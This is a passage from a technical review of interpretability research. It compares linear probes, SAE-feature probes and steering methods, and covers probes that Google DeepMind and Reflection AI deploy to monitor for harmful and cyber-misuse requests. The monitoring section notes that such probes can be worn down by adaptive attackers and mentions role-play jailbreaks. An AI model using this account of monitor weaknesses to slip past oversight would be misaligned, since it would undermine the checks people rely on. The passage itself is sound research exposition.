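Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 part-of-speech tags. "Run" might get tag 12, and it then keeps tag 12 everywhere, whether it is a noun or a verb. The language model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can only predict them by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. On the first layer of ELMo, an older model built from LSTMs, the results were:

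| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task, but it also learns random labels nearly as well, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, which would help with both the real task and the random labels.

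Critics accepted the need for a control but objected to this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that a word like "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but always has the same label in the control task. The ideal probe for such a task would only memorise each word's label, so the task is a poor match for real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper found it the most selective. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, which accounts for how difficult the labels are to extract.

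Researchers still use control tasks, but now adapt them to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning into another run will recover the answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising a state's position. The control probes are therefore trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position, which leaves position as the only clue. The real probes beat these controls by an average AUC of 0.28 on one model and 0.26 on another, so they were using more than position.

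### Removing what the probe found

Even a selective probe may find information that the model has but never uses. To test for this, Elazar and colleagues removed the information from BERT and measured the effect on its word predictions.

If $w$ has length one, we can remove a probe's direction from an activation with

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

For the French direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation (2, 1, −1), the dot product is 2, so $h'$ is (0.8, −0.6, −1), which has a dot product of zero with the French direction. Other directions may still carry the same information, so Elazar and colleagues trained a new probe on the edited activations and removed its directions. They repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

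BERT's word predictions from its last layer were about 94% accurate before any removal.

| Information removed | Probe accuracy beforehand | Word prediction afterwards | Word prediction after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Where a phrase starts | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

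The probe found phrase starts far more accurately than the 59.3% expected from guessing, yet BERT predicted words just as well with this information removed. Across all six properties studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property harmed BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and merely carry the information to the last one.

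The part-of-speech result is convincing because removing random directions did little harm and giving BERT the part-of-speech labels back restored its accuracy. Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations are important for word prediction, but their evidence is much weaker. Removing grammatical relations required deleting 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting 738 random dimensions did nearly as much damage.

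All of this matters to a researcher who wants to explain a model, but much less to a company that wants to block harmful requests. A detector can be useful even if the model ignores the information the detector reads, so the company can compare detectors by how well they detect such requests.

### Probes on features against probes on activations

A probe can also take SAE features as its input instead of the raw activation. The features cannot contain more information than the activation, because the SAE computes them from it, and the reconstruction error shows that they usually contain less. Researchers hoped that the features would still make the right answer easier to learn. If one feature already means "basketball player", a probe needs only a few examples to find it, whereas a probe trained on the 3,584 numbers of the raw activation could learn many accidental patterns.

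In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoder (SAE) features as concept detectors on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a headline made the front page and whether a sentence is grammatical. They used Gemma 2 9B and its public Gemma Scope SAEs. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average values at the last token differed most between the two classes. They compared it with logistic regression on the raw activations and with four other standard classifiers.

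When many methods are compared on a task, one can score best by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated a practitioner who tries every method, picks the one with the best validation score, and only then checks its test score. They ran the simulation with and without SAE probes among the options. When data was plentiful and balanced, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

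They had expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions, so they tried four:

- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples. Adding SAE probes made no meaningful difference on average.
- **Imbalanced classes:** between 5% and 95% of the examples had the concept. Again there was no meaningful difference.
- **Noisy labels:** they flipped up to half of the training labels. Here the validation labels were wrong too, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and it did no better.
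- **Shifted data:** the test texts differed from the training texts on eight tasks, for example by being in another language or by naming cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Logistic regression on the activations generalised better.

The first three results also held for Llama 3.1 8B, which was not tested on the shifted data. In one failure under shift, the best feature for detecting the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 on French translations. The feature was inactive on the French phrase, so it was closer to a feature for the English words than for living rooms.

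*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes a second large comparison, in which Wu and colleagues tested how well different methods detected 500 concepts in artificial texts, some written to contain a concept and others written without it. Four simpler methods detected the concepts better than the SAE did, including just asking a language model whether the concept was present.

The 113 tasks have since become a benchmark for comparing SAEs with one another. In Chanin's audit, this benchmark was the most reliable of the quality tests, though it still did not reliably distinguish variants of a single design. Kantamneni and colleagues had already used the tasks to compare eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

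### Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, which focused on one safety-relevant task, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. They wanted to know how well detection would work when users phrased such requests in new ways.

The probes were trained on 4,046 harmful and harmless prompts to Gemma 2 9B. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply, such as telling it to play a character. Some of the harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only for something innocent, like counting the words. The 3,850 prompts in the unfamiliar test set came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and innocent requests that were not in the training prompts.

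A linear probe on the activations scored an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training set. Probes with about 20 features fit it and did well on new prompts of the familiar kind, but they were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set, the reverse of what the team had expected. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

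Part of the problem was that the SAE discarded information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored 0.002 lower on familiar test prompts than one trained on the original activation, and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones.

Smith and colleagues could not say why the features fell short. The dictionary may lack some of the directions that make up harmful intent. Or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not help a sparse probe. They thought the result counted against SAEs either way, because people want to detect harmful intent. This and other disappointing results led them to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

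Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that the experiment tested a different claim. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts people understand, sparse probes on those concepts might not generalise better than ordinary probes. In Marks's view, the results show a limit of interpretability in general, in a setting where there was little reason to expect it to help. Another commenter pointed out that the model might represent something like "schmarmful intent", which nearly always agrees with the human labels but is not quite the same concept. An SAE that found this concept would describe the model correctly but still predict the human labels less accurately than a probe trained on them.

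Both objections seem right, but limited in scope. The experiment is good evidence about which method to use for detecting harmful requests, but not about whether SAE features are the model's own concepts. It also could not have shown SAEs to be much better, since a score of 0.999 leaves almost no room for improvement.

### How stronger baselines changed the picture

Some studies have found that SAE features did better than probes on the activations. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Gemma 2 models to detect jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic comments in several languages. They added up each feature's values over all the tokens in a text, then replaced the sum with 1 if it was above 1 and 0 otherwise. A logistic regression on these ones and zeros reached F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90 for toxic comments, compared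 with 0.80 to 0.85 for a probe on the activations.

They also used the features to predict whether Gemma 2 9B would answer a question correctly. Surprisingly, features from the 2B model predicted this about as well as features from the 9B model itself.

The comparison was uneven, though, because the feature classifier used information from every token and the activation probe used only the last token's activation. If an insult comes early in a long comment, that activation may contain little information about it. The feature classifier's lead was also less consistent than the main result suggests. When Gallifant and colleagues trained classifiers in one language and tested them in another, the full set of features had the best peak scores, but a selection of 10 to 50 features had a higher average.

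*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a 2024 Anthropic study, had also found features slightly better at detecting prompts about biological weapons. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, it used the maximum of each feature over the whole prompt and, for the baseline, the maximum of each entry of the activation. Taking the maximum of each entry makes little sense, because single entries of the residual stream have no special meaning. The baseline's input therefore contained information from the whole prompt, but in a form that was hard to use.

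Kantamneni and colleagues built a better baseline, which learns where to look. An attention probe has two learned vectors. One, $v$, scores each token for the concept, and the other, $q$, decides how much each token counts:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t \,(v \cdot h_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot h_s}}$$

They then repeated the comparison on a random selection of their tasks:

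| SAE probe reads | Activation probes read | SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% of tasks |
| All tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or all tokens | Last token or all tokens | 8.7% |

Anyone who stopped at the second row would have reported real progress for SAEs. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team's own account, describes how they were more than once "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" until they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

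This does not fully explain the results of Gallifant and colleagues. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, the two studies also differed in their data, their way of choosing features and their classifiers, and nobody has matched all of these. Kantamneni and colleagues found that replacing feature values with ones and zeros made no significant difference on their tasks. It is reasonable to suspect that much of the advantage came from reading the whole text, but nobody has yet tested this by running an attention probe on the toxic comments.

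### Discovering a concept and detecting one

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that they all concern detection, where the user supplies the concept and the method has to act on it. Many methods do this well. In discovery, the user wants to find out which concept matters, and a probe can't help because it needs labels.

One of their examples is a study by Movva and colleagues of what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on embeddings of the headlines, which are vectors that summarise a whole text, and picked out the features that best predicted clicks. A language model then described those features, and each description became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain topic get more clicks. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly or using older methods based on topics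 and phrases, and people rated the hypotheses as more helpful.

A feature that is too unreliable for detection can still be useful for discovery. Suppose a feature for "surprise" is active on only half of the surprising headlines. It would miss the other half if used as a detector, but it can still suggest the hypothesis that surprising headlines get more clicks. Researchers can then label all the headlines for surprise by some other method and check whether the surprising ones do get more clicks. This check will also show if the feature was misleading.

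The distinction fits the evidence fairly well, and Smith and colleagues also thought that SAEs were most promising for exploration. But Peng and colleagues drew it after the results were known, and they support the claim that SAEs help discover unknown concepts mainly with two lines of work. They also acknowledge a possible objection, that the most important problems involve concepts people already know about. For example, a company that wants to stop its model from helping with cyberattacks already knows which concept it is concerned about.

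### What has the probe picked up?

In an intermediate case, the user knows the concept but doesn't know whether the training data represents it properly. A probe will use anything that separates the two classes, and the user can't tell from its single direction what it used.

While building their dataset, Smith and colleagues found that one of the best features for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones was a feature for question marks, because the harmless prompts included questions and the harmful ones were all instructions. They corrected this and several other formatting differences before running the comparison, so the linear probe's excellent score partly reflects data that SAEs had helped to clean.

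Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. A feature that was active mostly on punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. They then found the same flaw without an SAE, by running their ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text and seeing that it was also most active on punctuation.

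Kantamneni and colleagues' other example is CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One feature seemed to be active on ungrammatical sentences, and many of the sentences where it disagreed with the labels really were ungrammatical. An ordinary probe also found such sentences. The researchers had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the vote went against the label in 25% of cases. All the classifiers trained on the original labels agreed with the vote about equally often overall. But on the sentences with disputed labels, the single feature did considerably better than the ordinary probe, perhaps because a classifier that uses one feature is much less able to fit mistakes in the labels.

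Features are a convenient way to inspect a dataset, though not the only one. Public collections of features already come with descriptions, and a list of features can reveal several independent flaws, while a probe's strongest examples reveal only the most prominent one. The SAE can come from a different model than the one the probe will monitor, because the flaws are in the text. The descriptions still need checking. For example, the feature that best detected places in Italy, with an AUC of 0.99, had the automatic description "names of researchers and scientific authors".

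People can also use the feature descriptions to correct a probe, which Marks considers a fairer test of interpretability than sparsity alone. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on a small scale. They had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, and kept only the best. This raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for one task and 0.052 for another, but did not help on a third. The gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift.

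### Probes as monitors

AI developers now run probes on live traffic. A probe takes almost no extra computation, because the model has to produce its activations anyway. Having a second language model read every conversation could double the cost of the service.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes made about as few errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Several of these researchers had also worked on the negative results for SAEs.

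Long prompts caused the most trouble. If a probe scores 10 tokens of a 1,000-token prompt at 5 and the rest at −1, the average is (50 − 990)/1,000 = −0.94, so a probe that averages token scores will classify the prompt as harmless. Attention probes can put more weight on the suspicious tokens, but they raised too many false alarms on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues had more success with probes that use the highest-scoring token, or the highest-scoring short stretch of tokens. These probes could be trained on short prompts and still handle long ones, which avoided the more than tenfold increase in computation needed to train on long prompts.

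Combining a probe with a language model gave the lowest error, below that of either one alone, though the error bars were wide. The probe classified the clear cases, and the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, went to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A second check is especially useful when the event being detected is rare. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 93% of harmful conversations but also flags 5% of harmless ones, only about one alarm in 55 will be correct.

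Until recently, probes used alone were usually less accurate than language models. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a probe that did better. Their company, Reflection AI, built it for its own model, Beam. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running memory of the conversation, so each score depends on earlier messages as well as the current token. They trained it on more than a million labelled pieces of conversation so that it could learn to flag a harmful request and then lower its score if the model refuses. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful pieces, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a language model reading the text, when both were set to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless conversations. Running the probe on an extra GPU slowed Beam's output by 0.6%.

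A language model labeled both the training and test data, so the 93.1% measures agreement with that model's interpretation of the company's policy. The model had more time for each label than a live monitor would, and it left out cases it could not decide. The probe was trained on this policy, which may explain part of its lead over Kimi K3.

Neither company's probes use SAE features. The probes are weakest against people who keep changing an attack until it works. Alfano and colleagues replayed a set of attacks on Beam and estimated that the probe would cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but attackers cannot adapt to the probe in a replay. Kramár and colleagues found that their own methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who could adapt.

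## Changing behaviour by editing features

A probe can find information that a model never uses, as it did with phrase boundaries in BERT. Similarly, two features may always be active together while only one affects the output. Researchers have to change one at a time to find out which, so they treat intervention as stronger evidence than correlation.

For example, Templeton and colleagues studied a code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Their examples of buggy code showed what activated the feature but not how it affected the model's output. So they set it to a large negative value on code that contained a bug, and the model predicted the output that the code would have produced without the bug. When they also added a marker for a new line of code, the model rewrote the code correctly, though the rewriting depended on details of the prompt. We wouldn't expect either effect if the feature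 were only correlated with bugs.

### Making the edit

Let $h$ be the activation, $z$ the feature values that the SAE computes from it, and $z'$ the same list with one value changed. The obvious edit is to decode $z'$ and pass $b + Dz'$ to the next layer. But an SAE never rebuilds an activation exactly, and this edit drops the part it misses, $e = h - (b + Dz)$. Adding that part back gives

$$h' = b + Dz' + e = h + D(z' - z)$$

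Suppose $b$ is zero and the dictionary has only one feature, the French direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). The activation (2, 1, −1) has a French value of 2, so the reconstruction is (1.2, 1.6, 0) and the error is (0.8, −0.6, −1).

| Edit | French left at 2 | French raised to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace $h$ with the decoded vector | (1.2, 1.6, 0) | (3, 4, 0) |
| Keep the error | (2, 1, −1) | (3.8, 3.4, −1) |

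Replacing $h$ changes the activation even when the researcher changes no feature. If later layers get the topic of the sentence from the third number, the model loses the topic, and the researcher may wrongly blame the French feature. The squared length of the error here is a third of the activation's. An error that large is realistic, since the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries were only guaranteed to explain at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

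For a single feature $i$, the error-preserving edit is $h' = h + (z'_i - z_i)\,d_i$. This adds a multiple of one direction, $d_i$, which could also come from a method that doesn't use an SAE.

An edited activation can be unnatural even when the error is kept. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that large feature values, or combinations of features that don't normally occur together, can put the model in a state that no text would produce. They suggest comparing the edit with one of the same length in a random direction, and trying feature values taken from real text.

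### The Golden Gate Bridge

Templeton and colleagues made Claude 3 Sonnet identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge by holding the bridge feature at ten times its highest observed value. Holding a feature for transport infrastructure at five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge when it otherwise would not have. They had labelled both features only from the text and images that activated them, and the labels correctly predicted the effects of these edits in conversations where the features had been inactive.

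Templeton and colleagues call such results compelling evidence that their interpretations match how the model uses the features. This is reasonable for the code-error feature, since suppressing it on buggy code changed the model's answer. The bridge result is weaker support because the feature was inactive until the researchers switched it on, at a strength the model never reaches by itself. It shows what effect the direction can have, but not how the model normally uses it. The researchers had also picked features with clear interpretations, and they did not test whether a simpler method could produce the same effects.

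### Steering without an SAE

The main simpler method is difference-in-means. A researcher collects texts with and without a concept, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts:

$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha w$$

If activations average (3, 2, 1) on French text and (1, 0, 1) on English text, $w$ is (2, 2, 0). The researcher chooses the strength $\alpha$.

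A probe's weights also give a direction, but often a worse one for steering. Suppose the first number in an activation is the concept plus some noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The best classifier subtracts the second number from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). The concept changes only the first number, so the difference in means points along (1, 0), but steering with the probe's weights would change the second number too.

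*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared these methods with SAEs, prompting and finetuning. It used two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models and took 500 concepts per layer from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope features. Methods that needed training data got 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

Wu and colleagues then tested whether each method could make the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three grades of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero, as when an answer just repeats "bridge". For methods with an adjustable strength, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on half of the instructions and measured the best one on the other half.

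| Method | Average of four layers | 9B model, layer 20 | 9B model, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA finetuning | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

LoRA trains small additions to the model's weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction both to detect a concept and to make the model write about it.

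Prompting steered the models best by a wide margin, which is not surprising for models trained to follow instructions. Difference-in-means beat the SAE by a much smaller margin, on about 59% of concepts if ties count as half. The probe steered worst of the six methods, even though it detected concepts well, with an AUC of 0.940.

Wu and colleagues also used the labelled examples to pick the SAE feature that best detected each concept. This raised the SAE's detection AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, but its steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. So the feature that best detects a concept isn't necessarily one that makes the model write about it.

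Taking the concepts from SAE labels can put the SAE at a disadvantage. The labels describe what activates a feature, often a particular word. If a label is wrong, the SAE has to produce a concept that its feature doesn't represent, while the other methods learn from examples of the concept itself. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAE's low score is at least partly due to poor labels.

### Steering the output language

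*CLaS-Bench* (2026) has fewer problems with labels because its concepts are 32 languages. Llama 3.1 8B gets 70 questions in each language and must answer in a chosen target language. The score, out of 100, is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the target language and the relevance of the answers to the questions. Difference-in-means scored 84.5 when applied to raw activations and 42.3 when applied to SAE feature values. Editing language-specific neurons scored 80.1, and an English instruction to use the target language scored 67.7.

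The two difference-in-means directions are closely related. Every activation is $b + Dz + e$, so if we average over target-language text and source-language text in the same layer and subtract, we get

$$\bar{h}_{\text{target}} - \bar{h}_{\text{source}} = D(\bar{z}_{\text{target}} - \bar{z}_{\text{source}}) + (\bar{e}_{\text{target}} - \bar{e}_{\text{source}})$$

Apart from its scale, the SAE direction is therefore the raw direction minus any language information the SAE left in its error. *CLaS-Bench* kept the error when editing, which protects the rest of the activation but does not restore the missing information to the steering direction. The SAE's scores varied a lot between languages, with 85.4 for Chinese but only 10.0 for Japanese, where the raw direction scored 84.6. One suggested reason is that the SAE's training data covered some languages poorly.

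Lamsiyah and colleagues caution against attributing the whole gap to the SAE features. SAEs were available for only five layers, and the selected settings edit layer 20 for the raw method and layer 25 for the SAE method. However, layer 20 was one of the five, so it was also available to the SAE method. The choice of strength is a more serious concern, because the selected SAE setting is 5, while CLaS-Bench reports in its text that performance was best at 15.

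### Choosing features by what they do

Most replies to AxBench argue that it steered with the wrong features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which mainly register patterns in the text, from output features, which make particular tokens more likely. Steering with a feature that was active on "primary" had almost no effect at moderate strength, and at high strength it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Steering with a feature in a later layer that promoted "hair" produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

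To find output features, Arad and colleagues use the model's weights to predict which 20 tokens a feature's direction will promote. They then amplify the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and measure how far the best-ranked of those tokens rises. This takes one run per feature and no labelled data. Few features scored highly both as input and as output features.

On the AxBench concepts for the 9B model, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 gave steering scores of 0.546 in layer 20 and 0.470 in layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement over the scores that AxBench published. When they reran the SAE without a filter, however, it scored 0.293 and 0.387, higher than the published results, perhaps because of different instructions or an unstable judge. Filtering alone therefore multiplied the score by about 1.9 in layer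 20 and 1.2 in layer 31.

The filter also removes the concepts whose features fail it, while the published scores for the other methods cover all the concepts. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may find no feature left for it.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each feature and tag, they checked how well the share of tokens on which the feature was active predicted the tag, and they kept the 50 best matches from each site. On several sites, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA did in AxBench.

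Jørgensen and Hansen's title says that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, but prompting still did better, and they did not rerun difference-in-means on the new tags. Like Arad and colleagues, they chose concepts for which a good feature existed. Dropping the output score from their selection made only a modest difference, which suggests that most of the improvement came from better labels. They call steering a form of "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

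It is still difficult to choose which features to edit. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are not the best set for steering. When a dictionary has split a concept into several features, adding the related ones can help. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the candidate features had all passed a preliminary test for changing the output probabilities, but the share that did not respond at any tested strength still ranged from 2.7% in layer 20 of a 9B model to 46% in layer 36. A feature in a late layer may promote a clear set of words but still need very strong steering to have an effect.

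A feature also acts through the later features it influences. In *Circuits Updates*, a set of preliminary notes from Anthropic, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) describe two features that were both active on the word "green" and promoted words for green. When the model had to name the colour of grass, pushing one of them down changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while pushing the other down had no effect.

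The feature that had no effect on the answer mostly influenced later features for colour codes, such as 00FF00. When Goel and colleagues asked for the code for green instead, pushing that feature down changed the answer to 0000FF, the code for blue. So a feature can affect the answer to one question without affecting the answer to a very similar one.

They then made ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature steered the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely each was to be that one. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given the texts that activated each feature. Adding the later features that each one influences improved the score to 0.381, and adding the promoted words as well improved it to 0.355. The evidence is weak because there were only ten groups, and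 the best score is still closer to random guessing than to perfect.

### An edit through an unused pathway

An edit can mislead even when it has exactly the predicted effect. In the three-number example from the first section, the edit moved a signal from an ignored number into a normally idle one. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model.

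The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a bottle of milk to". The right answer is the name that has appeared only once, here "Mary". Earlier work had shown that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 send a signal about the position of the repeated name, and that heads in later layers use it to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute almost nothing.

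Makelov and colleagues used an optimiser to look for a single direction that could carry the signal, searching the MLP's neurons and, separately, the residual stream after layer 8. They then copied each activation's component along that direction from one sentence into another that had the names in the opposite order. If the direction carries the signal, the model should prefer the wrong name after this change. A reduction of 100% in the table means the model has no preference on average.

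| What they copied | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

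The MLP's last matrix turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions have no effect on its output. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a signal read from those dimensions. Copying the whole activation, which includes everything in that direction, did not reduce the preference at all. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

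For the residual stream, they defined the ignored part as whatever the name-copying heads don't read, and removing that part made little difference. Residual-stream edits are less prone to this problem because every earlier contribution at that position passes through the same vector.

The problem also affects attempts to locate facts. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions in MLP layers that could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Removing the ignored part of each direction eliminated the effect. This could explain why an established method for rewriting facts works even on layers that don't seem to store the fact.

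Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom later worked on AxBench, disputed this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information, and think that flipping 4.2% of answers is too small an effect to show that the optimiser had found anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that closing half of the gap matters when several components contribute to one answer.

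Wu and colleagues also objected that the test for ignored parts can reject a correct direction. In the three-number example, the output is the sum of the second and third numbers, and only the third normally carries the signal. The correct direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of two parts, (0, 0.5, 0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), and the rest of the model ignores the second part. In a similar network with different weights, Wu and colleagues calculate that removing the ignored part leaves 20% of the effect.

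That figure depends on leaving the remaining direction at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length one restores the full effect, but does the same for the misleading direction, so the test does not distinguish between them in such a small network. The GPT-2 case is stronger because copying the whole MLP activation also failed, and earlier work had already traced the signal elsewhere.

### What a successful edit proves

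A controlled edit shows how setting a feature's direction to a particular value at a particular place in the model changes the output on the prompts tested. It does not by itself show that the unedited model uses that direction, and switching on an inactive feature gives little evidence about whether it does.

Reducing a feature that is already active is better evidence, because the answer may depend on a signal that was already there. But the edit should stop at zero. Goel and colleagues multiplied feature values by a negative number, which removes the signal and also pushes the model in the opposite direction. Features also overlap. Neighbours in the pentagon have a dot product of 0.31, so subtracting one direction at full strength lowers the reading along its neighbour by the same amount.

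If removing a feature has no effect, the model may still have been using it. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that another pathway can carry the same information, and Makelov and colleagues mention backup components that become active only after an edit.

The evidence for the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 goes beyond a successful edit. Makelov and colleagues showed that the earlier attention heads write to it, and that it has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 typically for two random directions. To support a feature in the same way, researchers have to identify what activates it and which later components use it, then check those links with further edits, as they do for attribution graphs.

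## Tracing a computation from feature to feature

Researchers can apply attribution to features inside a model to see how much each one contributed to later features and to the answer. Doing this for enough features produces a circuit, a network of features linked by their effects on one another. A circuit can show whether the model computed "Texas" as an intermediate step between "Dallas" and "Austin", which attribution scores for the words of the prompt cannot show.

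### Circuits built from SAE features

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream in every layer of Pythia-70M. They treated each feature as a node in a network, and included each SAE's reconstruction error as a node so that the nodes together still added up to the original activations.

In one task from Marks and colleagues, the model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", it should prefer "does" to "do", even though the plural "managers" is closer to the verb. To score a feature, we can replace its value with the one it has in a sentence with a plural subject and measure how much the model's preference changes. Doing this for every feature would take too many runs, so they estimated the effects using a version of integrated gradients.

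Marks and colleagues then kept only the highest-scoring nodes and replaced all others with their average values. Fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of the model's performance, whereas a circuit made of neurons needed about 1,500 to preserve half of it. This comparison favors the features, because an error node is a whole vector but counts as one node, just as a single-number neuron does. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely reduced performance.

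The circuit was limited to 86 nodes so that it could be labeled by hand. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the end of the clause about the managers and carry the information about the subject past it, and a third group promotes matching verb forms. The circuit preserved only 21% of the model's performance.

An incomplete circuit can still be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. On balanced data, it got the profession right only 61.9% of the time. A person then read through the features in the classifier's circuit and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to profession. This raised accuracy to 88.5%. Retraining afterwards raised it to 93.1%, about the same as training on balanced data from the start, without the need to collect examples of male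 nurses or female professors.

### Transcoders

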